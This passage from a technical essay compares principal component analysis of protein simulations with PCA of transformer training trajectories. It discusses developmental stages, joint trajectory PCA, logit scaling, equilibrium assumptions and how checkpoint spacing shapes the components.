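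The regression vector, by contrast, contains all 80 numbers the network returns for each sequence, five for each of 16 tokens, although the loss depends on only eight of them, the predictions. Training never compared the other 72 with a correct answer, but they still change because the network computes them from the same internal activity as the predictions. Some of the variance behind the 65% may therefore have nothing to do with how well the network solves its task.

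In both transformers, the three components together explain 78% of the variance. The lysozyme simulation needed 20 components to reach 90%, so the training paths look simple by comparison. However, a random walk in many dimensions also concentrates its variance in a few components.

### Vertices, cusps and forms

The 1993 study looked at how its scores were distributed. Hoogland and colleagues looked at the shape of the path instead. At almost any point on a plane curve there is a circle that fits it best, touching the curve and bending by the same amount. A vertex is a point where the fit is better than usual, so that for a while the curve runs along the circle as if it were orbiting the centre. If $Q$ is the centre, the squared distance

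$$D(t) = \lVert \gamma(t) - Q \rVert^2$$

has a first, second and third derivative of zero at a vertex.

The arch in the five-checkpoint example has a vertex at the third checkpoint, and the osculating circle there is centred on the mean output, which is the origin. With $t$ running from −2 to 2, the scores are $p_1 = \sqrt{2}\,t$ and $p_2 = (2 - t^2)/\sqrt{2}$, so the squared distance from the origin is $2 + t^4/2$. Its values at the five checkpoints are 10, 2.5, 2, 2.5 and 10, which change little near the middle and quickly towards the ends.

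A cusp is a point where the curve stops and may suddenly change direction. It is a vertex whose circle has shrunk to a point. Three components give three plots, one for each pair. The team looked for moments when every plot had a vertex or a cusp, and when the centres of their circles could all be projections of a single point in the three-dimensional space. It called such a point, together with its time, a form. Since the path circles this point, a form generally represents a set of outputs that the network moves towards for a while but never produces.

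The language model had two forms, at steps 7,000 and 17,700, and the regression model had four, at steps 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900. The team required all three plots to agree, partly to guard against artifacts of smoothing. It also checked five of the six forms by plotting the unsmoothed distance from each checkpoint to the form, and found the flat minimum that the definition requires.

The three-plot condition turns out to be very strict. Write $q_k$ for the form's coordinate along component $k$, and $D_{ij}$ for the squared distance in the plot of components $i$ and $j$. Then

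$$D_{12} + D_{13} - D_{23} = 2\,(p_1 - q_1)^2 ,$$

and similar combinations isolate the other two components. If all three distances are flat to third order, each of these squares must be too. Differentiating once and then again gives

$$(p_k - q_k)\,p_k' = 0, \qquad (p_k')^2 + (p_k - q_k)\,p_k'' = 0 .$$

According to the first equation, each score either equals the form's coordinate at that moment or is momentarily stationary. Hoogland and colleagues tested this and found rough agreement. For the language model, the scores not near a turning point were 109, −31 and 33, and the forms' coordinates were 99, −21 and 33. For the regression model, the corresponding scores were 45, 64 and 68, and the coordinates were 45, 61 and 63.

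The paper also gives the second equation, but the reported comparisons do not test it. If a score equals the form's coordinate, the second term vanishes and $p_k'$ must also be zero. All three scores would then have to stop changing at the same time. The team reports that this never happened in the full path, so its forms can meet the three-plot condition only approximately. The paper's more general definition avoids this problem because it requires only that the distance in the full three-dimensional space be flat.

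The team used plateaus in the local learning coefficient to set the boundaries between stages. This coefficient measures how freely the weights can vary around their current values without changing the loss (the more freedom, the lower the coefficient). The forms served only as supporting evidence.

The forms match the stage boundaries only loosely. In the language model, forms appeared 500 and 700 steps after the boundaries at steps 6,500 and 17,000, but none appeared near the boundaries at 900 and 8,500. In the regression model, one form appeared about 20,000 steps before the boundary at 126,000. Another, at 168,900, was far from any boundary, which the team took as a hint of a smaller stage within a larger one.

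Hoogland and colleagues dropped essential dynamics and the forms from the main text of the later version, retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They kept the local learning coefficient, and the stage boundaries did not change, so the division into stages had never depended on the principal components. The new text also cites Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on how hard it is to study a network's loss landscape with dimensionality reduction.

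### One set of components for many networks

In 2025, Carroll and colleagues used the method again, in a form better suited to comparisons. All four researchers had worked on the first version of the 2024 study. They wanted to know why some regression transformers first learn a general approach and later replace it with one specialised to their training data. They trained 24 transformers with the same architecture and starting weights, but varied the number of hidden rules in the training data. The number ranged from one to 32,768, and one network received new rules without limit.

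Joint trajectory PCA, which the team adapted from neuroscience, fits one set of components to all the runs. Analyzing each network separately would have produced 24 different sets of axes. "Component 2" would then have meant something different in each plot, so bends in different plots could not have been compared.

The method needs inputs that make sense for every network. Carroll and colleagues arranged the training data so that each set of rules contained all the smaller sets and all 24 networks shared one rule. The 512 fixed test sequences all follow this rule, so every network had trained on sequences of the same kind, though not on these particular ones. The team also kept only the 16 predictions per sequence that affect the loss.

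If $F_M$ is the table of outputs for the network trained on $M$ rules, with one row per checkpoint, the joint table stacks them all:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} F_1 \\ F_2 \\ \vdots \\ F_\infty \end{pmatrix}.$$

With 2,203 checkpoints per network, $F$ has 52,872 rows and 8,192 columns. The team subtracted the mean row and calculated the components of the whole table. It then projected each network's rows onto these components, producing 24 curves on the same axes.

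These components do not describe movement alone. Since every network contributes the same number of checkpoints, the joint covariance matrix splits into two parts:

$$C = \frac{1}{24}\sum_M C_M + \frac{1}{24}\sum_M (\bar{x}_M - \bar{x})(\bar{x}_M - \bar{x})^\top .$$

The first sum averages the covariance matrices of the individual runs. The second measures how far apart the runs' averages are. For example, if output A goes from 0 to 2 in two runs, while output B stays at 0 in one and at 10 in the other, the leading joint component is B, although neither run moves along it. The 24 transformers all started from the same point, so any separation between them developed during training. But a large joint component can still reflect differences between the networks more than change within any of them.

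Carroll and colleagues also used the shared axes to plot points that no network produced. The best possible predictions for these regression problems are known. Ridge regression is best when the rules are unlimited, and it works for rules the network has never seen. When there are only $M$ rules, the best method is an average of those rules, weighted toward the ones that fit the examples so far. Carroll and colleagues calculated both methods' answers on the 512 sequences and projected them into the same plane. They left these points out of the PCA, so the points did not affect the axes. The second component correlated with the difference between the two methods.

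The first two joint components explain 27.5% of the variance, whereas the first two components of the single runs in 2024 explained 71% and 73%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the joint components are fitted to 24 paths at once and the outputs also differ. But nearly three-quarters of the variance lies outside the plane of the first two joint components, so two points that look close together in the plot may be far apart in the full space. The team therefore also measured the distance between each network and the ideal methods using the complete output vectors.

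Besides networks with different training data, the joint method could also compare runs that differ only in their random seed, as Carroll and colleagues note.

The choice of checkpoints also affects the result, because the calculation gives every saved checkpoint the same weight. In the five-checkpoint example, using only the first three would put 98% of the variance along a direction that is almost purely output B. Carroll and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and added others on a logarithmic schedule, which is densest early in training. The curves looked much the same when they repeated the analysis with only the logarithmic checkpoints, but using only the evenly spaced ones changed the curves enough that they suggested other directions of change dominate in that case.

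## Choosing coordinates, alignment and scale

Rotating the coordinate axes leaves principal components unchanged, but stretching one axis does not. In the earlier case of two atoms with variances of 5 and a covariance of 4, the first component gave both atoms equal weight and explained 90% of the variance. If someone records the second atom's position in units half as large, all its numbers double, and the covariance matrix becomes

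$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 8 \\ 8 & 20 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first component is now about $(0.40, 0.92)$ and explains 94% of the variance, although the atoms moved the same way as before. Few people would mix units like this by accident, but anyone who uses the method has to choose which quantities to record, how to align the states and how much weight to give each number. These choices can change the components just as much.

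### Removing a protein's rotation and translation

A protein's drift and tumbling do not change the distances between its atoms, so there is a firm physical reason to remove both, as the 1993 study did. Once the frames' centres of mass coincide, a least-squares fit finds the rotation $R$ that minimises

$$E(R) = \sum_i w_i \,\lVert R\,x_i - y_i \rVert^2 ,$$

where $x_i$ is the position of atom $i$ in the frame, $y_i$ its position in a reference structure, and $w_i$ a weight, often the atom's mass.

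Alignment works perfectly for a rigid body, but for a flexible one the result depends on which parts are aligned. When a pair of scissors opens, for example, aligning all the frames on the left blade leaves only the right blade moving, while aligning them on both blades makes each swing through half the angle. The scissors open equally far in both cases, but the covariances differ. David and Jacobs warn that the choice of atoms for the fit affects the principal components, and suggest leaving out very flexible tails.

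Hayward and de Groot consider any frame an equally good reference, but *Covariance analysis*, in the manual for the widely used simulation package GROMACS, requires one that represents the whole set of structures. The choice matters little for a compact protein, whose frames all look alike, but more for a floppy peptide. Hayward and de Groot add that analyses being compared should all use the same reference.

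Fitting is also a problem for floppy peptides, because a loose chain may fit the reference almost equally well in two orientations. A slight change of shape can then switch the best fit from one orientation to the other, and the fitted trajectory jumps although the molecule hardly moved. Gapsys and de Groot (2013), in *Optimal Superpositioning of Flexible Molecule Ensembles*, found such jumps in simulations of two peptides, 40 and 15 amino acids long, after fitting every frame to the initial structure. When they superimposed the frames before and after a jump directly on each other, the two were much more alike, so the fit had created the jump.

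One remedy is a progressive fit, which superimposes each frame on the one before. Gapsys and de Groot point out that rounding errors then accumulate and the total variance grows, which again creates artificial motion. They propose rotations that keep the total variance small and each frame close to the previous one, or to the frames most similar to it in shape. This prevents the jumps, but there is still no unique way to decide how much of a flexible molecule's movement counts as rotation.

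*Towards a Benchmark for Markov State Models* (2023) shows how much this can matter for HP35, a small protein that repeatedly folds and unfolds. Markov state models divide a protein's shapes into states and estimate how quickly it moves between them. A model built from alpha-carbon positions, aligned on the protein's three helices, put all the unfolded shapes into one state and made the slowest process five times too fast. Replacing principal component analysis with a method that finds slow directions improved the timescales considerably, but the states remained rather poor because neither method can separate rotation from internal motion once the coordinates mix them.

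Network outputs need no such fit, because each entry of the output vector belongs to the same input at every checkpoint, and swapping interchangeable hidden units doesn't change the outputs. Researchers who compare the weights of separate runs have to account for these swaps, but Carroll and colleagues could stack the outputs of 24 networks in one table without aligning them.

### The free constant in the logits

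Raw logits do contain one kind of movement that means nothing. Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit in a prediction leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_j + c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_j}}{e^c \sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_j .$$

In the earlier three-token example, raising the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 7, 6 and 5 therefore leaves the prediction unchanged but moves the vector 8.7 units. Swapping the first two original logits, to get 1, 2 and 0, changes which token is most likely but moves the vector only 1.4 units.

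Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Such a shift can still occur during training as a side effect of other changes, because the same weights influence many logits. A steady upward drift of all the logits could then become a leading component even though it has no effect on any prediction.

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean logit from each prediction. Both (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) then become (1, 0, −1). This is the same operation as moving a protein's centre of mass to the origin, and the justification is just as firm. Another remedy is to use log-probabilities,

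$$\log p_j = z_j - \log \sum_k e^{z_k} ,$$

which are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 for both sets of logits.

Centring the logits or converting them to log-probabilities requires the logits for the whole vocabulary, but Hoogland and colleagues describe an analysis that uses only one logit per chosen token. If that logit rises from 2 to 7, the token may have become more probable, or all 5,000 logits may have risen by 5, which leaves the prediction unchanged. An analyst who wants to keep one number per token should therefore centre or convert the logits before discarding the others. Regression transformers do not have this problem, because adding 5 to a numerical prediction changes it.

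### Which atoms and which inputs

Most protein studies analyse only the alpha carbons or the backbone. The 1993 study found that leaving out the side chains hardly changes the leading components, because side chains largely move with the backbone. Hayward and de Groot add that a backbone analysis avoids spurious correlations between the slow fluctuations of some side chains and the motion of the backbone. Large motions tend to hide small ones, so David and Jacobs recommend analysing a region separately if its small motions are of interest.

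Any selection of atoms comes from a finite list, but researchers sample a language model's inputs from a practically unlimited supply of text. The mix of texts in the sample helps determine the components.

Suppose a network's output on input A has a variance of 1 over training, its output on B has a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated. The first component is B alone, with 80% of the variance. Now add eight more inputs on which the output always changes exactly as it does on A. In the direction in which these nine outputs move together, the variance is

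$$u^\top C u = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9} 1 = 9 .$$

The first component now consists of the A-like inputs and explains 9/13, or 69%, of the variance, although the network's training has not changed. Including an input nine times has the same effect as multiplying its output by three. This effect depends on the nine outputs changing together. If they varied independently, each would have its own direction with a variance of 1, and B would remain the first component.

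The 2024 language model may be an example. When Hoogland and colleagues examined its first form, many of the largest positive logits belonged to tokens at the end of a word, where the next token began with a space, and many of the largest negative ones belonged to tokens in the middle of a word. The first principal component had a similar pattern. Every token in a text is followed by one that either begins with a space or doesn't, so every sampled token can contribute to this contrast. A skill that matters for only a few of the sampled tokens must produce much larger changes to reach the same variance.

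The results also depend on which positions in a sequence are analyzed. In the regression problems of Carroll and colleagues, the hidden rule consists of eight numbers. The two ideal methods, ridge regression and the weighted average of known rules, differ most in the early predictions, when there are too few examples to determine the rule. Analyzing only the last few predictions would therefore show less of the contrast that appeared in the second joint component.

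The choice of rule has a similar effect. The team tested all 24 networks on the one rule they share, which makes the comparison fair but gives little information about unfamiliar rules. They measured the loss on unfamiliar rules separately, and networks trained on an intermediate number of rules first improved and then got worse. Both sets of inputs are reasonable, and since there is no physical principle for choosing between them, the choice depends on which behaviour one wants to study.

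### Masses, correlations and angles

Atomic positions share a unit, so a large variance always means that an atom travels far. One can still weight them. GROMACS defines the covariance matrix as

$$C_{ij} = \big\langle \sqrt{m_i}\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,\sqrt{m_j}\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j) \big\rangle ,$$

and lets the user insert either the atomic masses or 1 for every $m$. The purpose of the analysis settles this choice. According to Hayward and de Groot, a comparison with normal modes requires masses and an all-atom analysis, because normal modes follow from equations of motion that contain the masses. Amadei and colleagues, who were interested in displacements, left them out.

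In practice, mass weighting sometimes makes no difference. *All-Atom Simulations Reveal the Effect of Membrane Composition*, a study of an immune receptor, used mass-weighted covariances of alpha carbons, which all have the same mass.

Using a correlation matrix is equivalent to dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all have a variance of 1. For example, two atoms in a protein's core might each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9, while a third atom, in a loose tail, has a variance of 100 and moves independently of them. If each atom moves along one line, the first component of the covariance matrix is the tail's motion, which explains 98% of the variance. With the correlation matrix, the first component is the joint motion of the core atoms, which explains 63%, and the tail's motion explains 33%.

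David and Jacobs recommend using the correlation matrix when the standard deviations are very uneven, so that rare, large displacements don't dominate. They warn, however, that this inflates the contribution of coordinates that hardly move. They usually find similar results with the covariance and correlation matrices, and suggest trying both. Another drawback of correlations is that they rescale each atom's $x$, $y$ and $z$ coordinates separately, so rotating the reference structure can change the components.

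Internal coordinates describe a protein's shape without its orientation, so the structures need no fitting. One option is to use dihedral angles, which measure rotation about bonds. However, equal changes in two angles can have very different effects. A 5-degree rotation about a bond between two lobes moves an atom 3 nanometres from the axis by about 0.26 nanometres, and many other atoms move with it. The same rotation at the end of a side chain moves only a few atoms. Hayward and de Groot therefore warn that an analysis of angles can easily miss a relevant motion of whole domains. Such an analysis can also create artificial correlations, and its components are harder to convert back into motions of the structure.

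Distances between atoms don't require a fit either, but there are too many of them. Ten alpha carbons have 45 pairwise distances, and the 129 in hen egg-white lysozyme have 8,256. David and Jacobs find the resulting components hard to interpret beyond about ten amino acids. Fitted Cartesian coordinates are a good compromise for compact proteins, because the fit is reliable and distances keep their ordinary meaning. This changes when a protein unfolds, as in the case of HP35.

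### Logits, probabilities and growing confidence

For a network that predicts quantities, the training loss can supply a scale. Hoogland and colleagues point out that if $a^*$ is the vector of correct outputs, the squared distance

$$\lVert a_t - a^* \rVert^2 = \sum_i \big(f_{w_t}(x_i) - f^*(x_i)\big)^2$$

is the squared error on the chosen inputs, up to a constant factor. A unit of distance from the correct answers thus has a definite meaning. This suits the 16 predictions that Carroll and colleagues kept. It fits the regression analysis of 2024 less well, because most of the outputs in that analysis had no correct answer.

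Language models train on the logarithm of a probability instead, and distances between their logits have no such direct link to the loss. Three changes in a three-token prediction show how much the choice of scale matters:

| Change in the logits | Distance in raw logits | Distance in centred logits | Distance in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rise by 5: (2, 1, 0) to (7, 6, 5) | 8.7 | 0 | 0 |
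| The favourite changes: (2, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.59 |
| Confidence grows: (10, 5, 0) to (20, 10, 0) | 11.2 | 7.1 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the model already gives the first token a probability of more than 99%, so doubling the logits hardly changes the prediction. Yet the centred logits move five times as far as they do when the most likely token changes. If a network only becomes more confident, its centred logits are $z_t = s_t v$, where $v$ is a fixed pattern and $s_t$ grows. Their covariance matrix is $\mathrm{Var}(s)\, v v^\top$, so a single component explains all the variance. A large first component in logits may therefore reflect little more than growing confidence.

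Probabilities avoid this, but they can make changes that greatly affect the loss look small. A token whose probability falls from one in a hundred to one in a million barely moves on this scale, but the loss when that token comes next rises from 4.6 to 13.8. Log-probabilities match the loss for the correct token but give great weight to the many unlikely tokens. Suppose a model with 5,000 tokens starts with equal logits and raises one of them by 10. In centred logits, the squared distance is about 100, almost all of it from that token. In log-probabilities, it is about 14,300, and more than 99% comes from the other 4,999 tokens, each of which has become about five times less likely.

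Because variance depends on squares, a few extreme outputs can also have a large influence, as the loose tail of a protein can. In the second form of the 2024 language model, the first five examples of strongly negative logits all came from places where the text repeated the Unicode replacement character, which marks unreadable text. Dividing each output by its standard deviation would limit the influence of outputs that vary a lot, but would also magnify noise on inputs where the network hardly changes. Analysts of language models have no agreed rule for choosing between raw and standardized outputs, and a component that appears with only one of them may reflect the scale more than the training.

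The choice of origin is also a convention. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) analyses weights at 51 checkpoints without centring them (subtracting their mean), to preserve the direction of displacement from the starting point. Centring keeps a straight drift on one line, since it turns the positions 0, 1 and 2 into −1, 0 and 1. The paper's argument that centring removes the steady drift and spreads it across all the components is therefore incorrect for a straight drift. Centring does change what the analysis measures, from how far the network has moved from its start to the spread around the average of the run.

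## Fluctuation around equilibrium versus one-way change in training

A protein in equilibrium keeps moving, but the probability of finding it in any given state stays the same, so early and late frames of a trajectory come from the same distribution. Amadei and colleagues began their 1993 theory with this assumption. Under it, the mean is a typical structure around which the protein fluctuates, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how freely the protein moves along a component, through the spring formula $\lambda = k_B T/k$, where $k$ is the spring constant. A longer simulation makes the estimates of the mean and eigenvalues more precise without changing the values they approach.

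Training, by contrast, is meant to change a network's state. Random starting weights and a random order of examples make every run different, so an output has a probability at each step, but these probabilities change as training proceeds.

Protein researchers usually cut out the parts of a simulation that most resemble a training run. In their 1999 study of energy minima, Amadei and colleagues simulated the protein initiation factor 1 for 1.35 nanoseconds and analysed only the last 1.0. Banerjee, Hassanali and Laio (2026), in *Investigating causality between principal components in protein dynamics*, used only the first 0.65 milliseconds of a 1-millisecond simulation of ubiquitin, a small protein, because the protein's shape changed mildly at about that point. For NTL9, which folds and unfolds repeatedly, they used stretches of more than 200 microseconds in which it stayed folded. An analyst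 of a neural network, by contrast, wants to study the initial approach and the later transitions.

### What the mean and the eigenvalues measure

In the five-checkpoint example, the mean output is (2, 3), but the network never produces it. The path curves around the mean, and even the closest checkpoint is 1.41 units away. The mean also depends on when the run stops. If training continued while the outputs stayed at their final values of (5, 4), each new checkpoint would move the mean closer to that point. A protein that switches between two shapes can also have a mean that lies between them, but once it has visited both many times, a longer simulation hardly changes the mean.

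An eigenvalue changes its meaning even more. Suppose that a network moves a distance $L$ along some direction during a run, and that the checkpoints are evenly spaced. If it moves at a steady speed, the variance is $L^2/12$. If it jumps the whole distance after a fraction $f$ of the run, the variance is

$$f(1-f)\,L^2 ,$$

which is $L^2/4$ for a jump halfway through but only about $L^2/100$ for a jump after 1% of the run. The network covers the same distance in each case, and only the timing differs. Variance does not require any net movement either. In the five-checkpoint example, the second score ends where it started and still accounts for 26% of the variance.

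A linear model shows how far this departs from the spring formula. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* tracks the residuals of such models, which are the differences between their predictions and the targets. Let $K$ be the matrix of inner products between the inputs. Under gradient descent with small steps, the residual along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\kappa$ shrinks as

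$$r(t) = r(0)\, e^{-\kappa t}$$

in suitable units of time, so $\kappa$ plays the part of a stiffness. The variance of the residual over a run of length $T$ is then

$$r(0)^2 \left[ \frac{1-e^{-2\kappa T}}{2\kappa T} - \left(\frac{1-e^{-\kappa T}}{\kappa T}\right)^{2} \right].$$

| $\kappa T$ | Share of the starting gap closed | Variance divided by $r(0)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.033 |
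| 3 | 95% | 0.066 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.040 |
| 100 | practically all | 0.005 |

In a protein, a direction ten times stiffer always has a tenth of the variance, but in training the variance first rises with stiffness and then falls. The network has barely started to move along the softest direction, while along the stiffest it reached its final value almost at once and then stayed there. Training ten times longer multiplies every $\kappa T$ by ten, which raises the variance of the softest direction in the table about fortyfold and cuts the variance of the direction that had $\kappa T = 10$ to about an eighth.

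The starting gaps also differ. In the paper's setup, the average of $r(0)^2$ is $\sigma_w^2\kappa + y_\kappa^2$, where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the initial weights and $y_\kappa$ is the component of the targets along the eigenvector. A large eigenvalue of the covariance matrix may therefore come from the targets, the random initial weights or the length of training.

The end of a long run looks more like equilibrium. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, so a network near a minimum of the loss keeps jittering if the step size stays constant. Take a single weight $x$ with stiffness $k$, step size $\eta$ and gradient noise of variance $s^2$. One step changes $x$ to $(1-\eta k)x$ plus noise of variance $\eta^2 s^2$, and the variance of $x$ stops changing when it reaches

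$$v = \frac{\eta s^2}{k(2-\eta k)} \approx \frac{\eta s^2}{2k} .$$

This has the form of the spring formula, with $\eta s^2/2$ in place of $k_B T$. But a protein has the same temperature in every direction, whereas the noise $s^2$ can differ from one direction of weight space to another. If the noise is proportional to the stiffness, every direction has the same variance and the eigenvalues contain no information about stiffness.

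Hoogland and colleagues raised the possibility that parts of a network settle while others keep learning. They had estimated the local learning coefficient throughout training, although the theory behind the estimate requires the network to be at a local minimum of the loss. The estimates seemed meaningful anyway, so they asked whether training has a "stably evolving equilibrium" with respect to some quantity other than the full loss.

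Their toy model describes one way this could happen. For some inputs, the network can easily reach a heuristic, an imperfect solution. It learns this quickly, so its distance from the heuristic on those inputs reaches a minimum while the loss on the other inputs keeps falling slowly. An analysis limited to the settled outputs and the right stretch of training might then have something like a meaningful mean. However, the model assumes the separation into fast and slow learning without deriving it, so a researcher would have to show for each network that the chosen outputs had settled.

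### Evidence that a protein's small motions are spring-like

Amadei and colleagues treated the narrow components of lysozyme as near-constraints because their scores had Gaussian distributions. *Harmonic and anharmonic aspects in the dynamics of BPTI* (Hayward, Kitao and Gō, 1994) added an independent check by comparing a 200-picosecond simulation of pancreatic trypsin inhibitor in vacuum with a normal mode analysis around a single energy minimum. Unlike the other components, the first principal component appeared to cross energy barriers. The higher components had nearly Gaussian distributions, and without the first component, the two methods largely agreed.

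The variances of the higher components were on average about twice what the normal modes predicted, so the protein moved about 1.4 times as far as it would have in a single minimum. This factor of two appeared to have settled by the end of the 200 picoseconds. To explain it, Hayward, Kitao and Gō (1995) proposed in *Harmonicity and anharmonicity in protein dynamics* that, over a large subspace, the free energy surface the protein explores is roughly a parabola with the same shape as the one at a single minimum, but wider. A Gaussian distribution is therefore good evidence of spring-like behaviour overall, but it does not show that the protein stayed in one minimum.

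The follow-up also measured how far each component departs from harmonic motion instead of judging it by eye. The components divided at a frequency of 80 cm⁻¹, or a period of about 0.4 picoseconds. The slower, anharmonic ones made up 12% of the variables and 98% of the total fluctuation. This supports the split that Amadei and colleagues proposed, but the anharmonic share of the variables is larger than their plots of lysozyme suggested. In those plots, all the non-Gaussian components were among the first 10 of 387. The two studies used different proteins and simulation conditions, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

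The 1999 study looked at how the scores move over time. Amadei and colleagues started many short simulations from nearly the same position along the first three components, with different initial velocities, and measured the average squared displacement. For initiation factor 1 they combined 101 such runs of 30 picoseconds each. The displacement followed the formula

$$\langle \Delta q^2(t)\rangle \approx c + 2D\,t + A\,\tau\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau}),$$

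where $c$ is a constant. The last term describes fast movement that dies away after a time $\tau$, and the middle term a slower diffusion with constant $D$. For initiation factor 1, $\tau$ was 2.2 picoseconds and $D$ was 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ nm² per picosecond. For the B1 domain of protein G, the study's other test protein, the values were 2.8 picoseconds and 1.9 × 10⁻⁴.

Amadei and colleagues suggested that the protein first diffuses inside one roughly parabolic energy well, then moves more slowly from well to well across a basically flat free energy surface. They argued that movement between wells is slower because the rest of the protein has to adjust each time the large motions enter a new well.

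Diffusion in a folded protein is limited, so the squared displacement from the average position eventually levels off at the eigenvalue. The time this takes roughly measures how long a component needs to equilibrate. In the B1 domain it was about 50 picoseconds for components 9 to 11, about 15 for components 19 to 21, and less than 1 from the 50th component on. The simulation that supplied the components lasted 1,200 picoseconds, or about 24, 80 and more than 1,200 of these periods respectively. The eigenvalues of the narrow components therefore average over many returns to the centre, while a training run may contain no such returns.

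### Small variances in training

Even if a network's outputs barely vary in a direction, they may still be able to. As we saw with the linear model, the network may have moved early and quickly in that direction, or it may have hardly begun to move. There may also be too few checkpoints.

A set of $T$ saved states can vary in at most $T - 1$ directions. The lysozyme simulation in water had many more frames than coordinates, so this limit did not force any eigenvalue to be zero.

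Most single training runs fall on the other side of this limit, with fewer checkpoints than outputs. Each of Carroll and colleagues' runs has 2,203 checkpoints and 8,192 outputs, so at least 5,990 directions have exactly zero variance. In the 2024 regression analysis, with 5,000 checkpoints and 81,920 outputs, at least 76,921 directions, or 94% of the total, have zero variance. Saving twice as many checkpoints would allow thousands more components to have some variance without giving the network any more freedom to change. The joint analysis by Carroll and colleagues avoids the problem because its table has 52,872 rows and only 8,192 columns.

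Networks have some real linear constraints. The probabilities for all the tokens in a vocabulary add up to 1 at every checkpoint, so an output vector that contains all of them has zero variance in the direction where they rise together. If the same text appears twice among the fixed inputs, the difference between the two outputs is always zero. A linear model with 10 weights, tested on 100 inputs, can only produce output vectors that lie in a 10-dimensional subspace. In these cases the zero variance follows from how the network or the inputs are built, so more checkpoints would not change it. For any other direction, a more convincing test would be to train a copy of the network with an extra loss term that rewards movement along that direction, and see whether the outputs move.

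The shape of a score's distribution is weaker evidence in training than in a protein simulation. Steady movement produces a flat distribution, and a sudden jump produces two peaks. A score that approaches its final value exponentially produces a peak at that value with a long tail on one side. None of these shapes is evidence for or against energy barriers. A Gaussian distribution could come from jitter around a settled value or from many small, unrelated changes at different times.

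Some evidence on minor components comes from Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) applied principal component analysis to all the model sizes together. Scores on the leading components were similar for all sizes, so the models' paths overlapped, while the lower components looked more like noise.

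At the end of training, predictions diverged more between models of different sizes than between consecutive checkpoints of one model. The paper takes this as consistent with the models following separate paths in the lower components. If so, these components contain lasting differences between models as well as noise. Setting the narrow components to zero in a protein analysis discards small vibrations around a known centre, but doing the same here could remove what distinguishes one model from another.

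### Checkpoint spacing as a choice of weights

In an equilibrium simulation, the timing of saved frames matters little because they all come from the same distribution. Keeping only every tenth frame makes the covariances noisier but does not change the values they approach. In training, the spacing of checkpoints determines how much each part of the run contributes to the covariances.

The five-checkpoint example makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose that the network stays at its final outputs and the analyst saves four more checkpoints there, so that the last one counts five times. The mean moves from (2, 3) to about (3.3, 3.4), and the covariance matrix becomes

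$$C \approx \begin{pmatrix} 3.72 & 1.46 \\ 1.46 & 1.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The angle between the first component and the axis of output A falls from 45 to 28 degrees, and the component's explained variance rises from 74% to 82%, although the path is the same as before. An analyst who saw only the components might conclude that the second run was simpler and mostly involved output A.

Hoogland and colleagues note that interesting structure often develops on a logarithmic time scale, so researchers often space their checkpoints unevenly. On a purely logarithmic schedule from step 1 to step 100,000, each factor of ten gets the same number of checkpoints. The first fifth of them covers steps 1 to 10, and the last fifth covers 90% of the run. Now suppose that a network makes two changes of equal size in separate directions, one at step 1,000 and the other at step 50,000:

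| Spacing | Variance of the early change | Variance of the late change | Direction of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.01 $L^2$ | 0.25 $L^2$ | About 1 degree from the late change |
| Logarithmic | 0.24 $L^2$ | 0.06 $L^2$ | About 11 degrees from the early change |

The run's leading component thus depends on how the checkpoints are spaced. Both results are valid, because even spacing averages over training steps and logarithmic spacing averages over orders of magnitude of steps. For a protein, physical time and equilibrium determine which average to use, but training has no equally natural choice. One could also space checkpoints by the distance travelled in output space, which would prevent a long final plateau from dominating the average.

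This fits what Carroll and colleagues found when they varied their checkpoint schedule. Only about 700 of their 2,203 checkpoints were logarithmically spaced ones added to the evenly spaced set, but leaving them out changed which directions seemed to dominate. The number of test sequences mattered less, since the curves were fairly stable with 16 or more.

*Mode Dynamics* (2026) measured the effect of thinning out an evenly spaced schedule. In five training runs, it compared the five leading modes at a spacing of 100 steps with those at wider spacings. The overlap, measured as the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces, was 0.850 at 200 steps, 0.743 at 500 and 0.527 at 1,000. Part of the decline may come from how the study ranks its modes, because the intervals used for ranking also lengthen with the spacing. Even at 1,000 steps, two modes reached the study's 90% threshold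 in every run. A training path can therefore look equally low-dimensional at two spacings even when its leading directions differ substantially.

Wide gaps between checkpoints can also make a gradual bend look like a sharp corner. In the five-checkpoint example, the path turns by 53 degrees at the third checkpoint and by 30 degrees at the second and fourth. If the analyst keeps only the first, third and fifth checkpoints, the outputs are (1, 0), (1, 4) and (5, 4), and the path has a single right-angled corner. On a logarithmic schedule, this problem worsens as training continues. With ten checkpoints per factor of ten, the gap is about 26 steps near step 100 but about 13,000 near step 50,000. A late bend that takes 10,000 steps could fit between two checkpoints and look instantaneous. Hoogland and colleagues warn of this artifact and use it to explain the sharp turn in the earlier trajectories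 of Olsson and colleagues. Before treating a corner as a sudden event, a researcher can save more checkpoints around it and see whether it becomes rounder.

### Uncorrelated components that depend on each other

Uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other, which was a problem for the plan to simulate proteins in the essential subspace alone. According to Hayward and de Groot, large and small motions influence each other in complicated ways. Later methods kept all the coordinates and only encouraged movement along the leading ones.

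Banerjee and colleagues asked whether knowing one component helps to predict another. Ordinary time-delayed correlations cannot show the direction of influence at equilibrium, because the simulated dynamics look statistically the same forwards and backwards. The correlation between component 1 now and component 2 later therefore equals the correlation between component 2 now and component 1 later.

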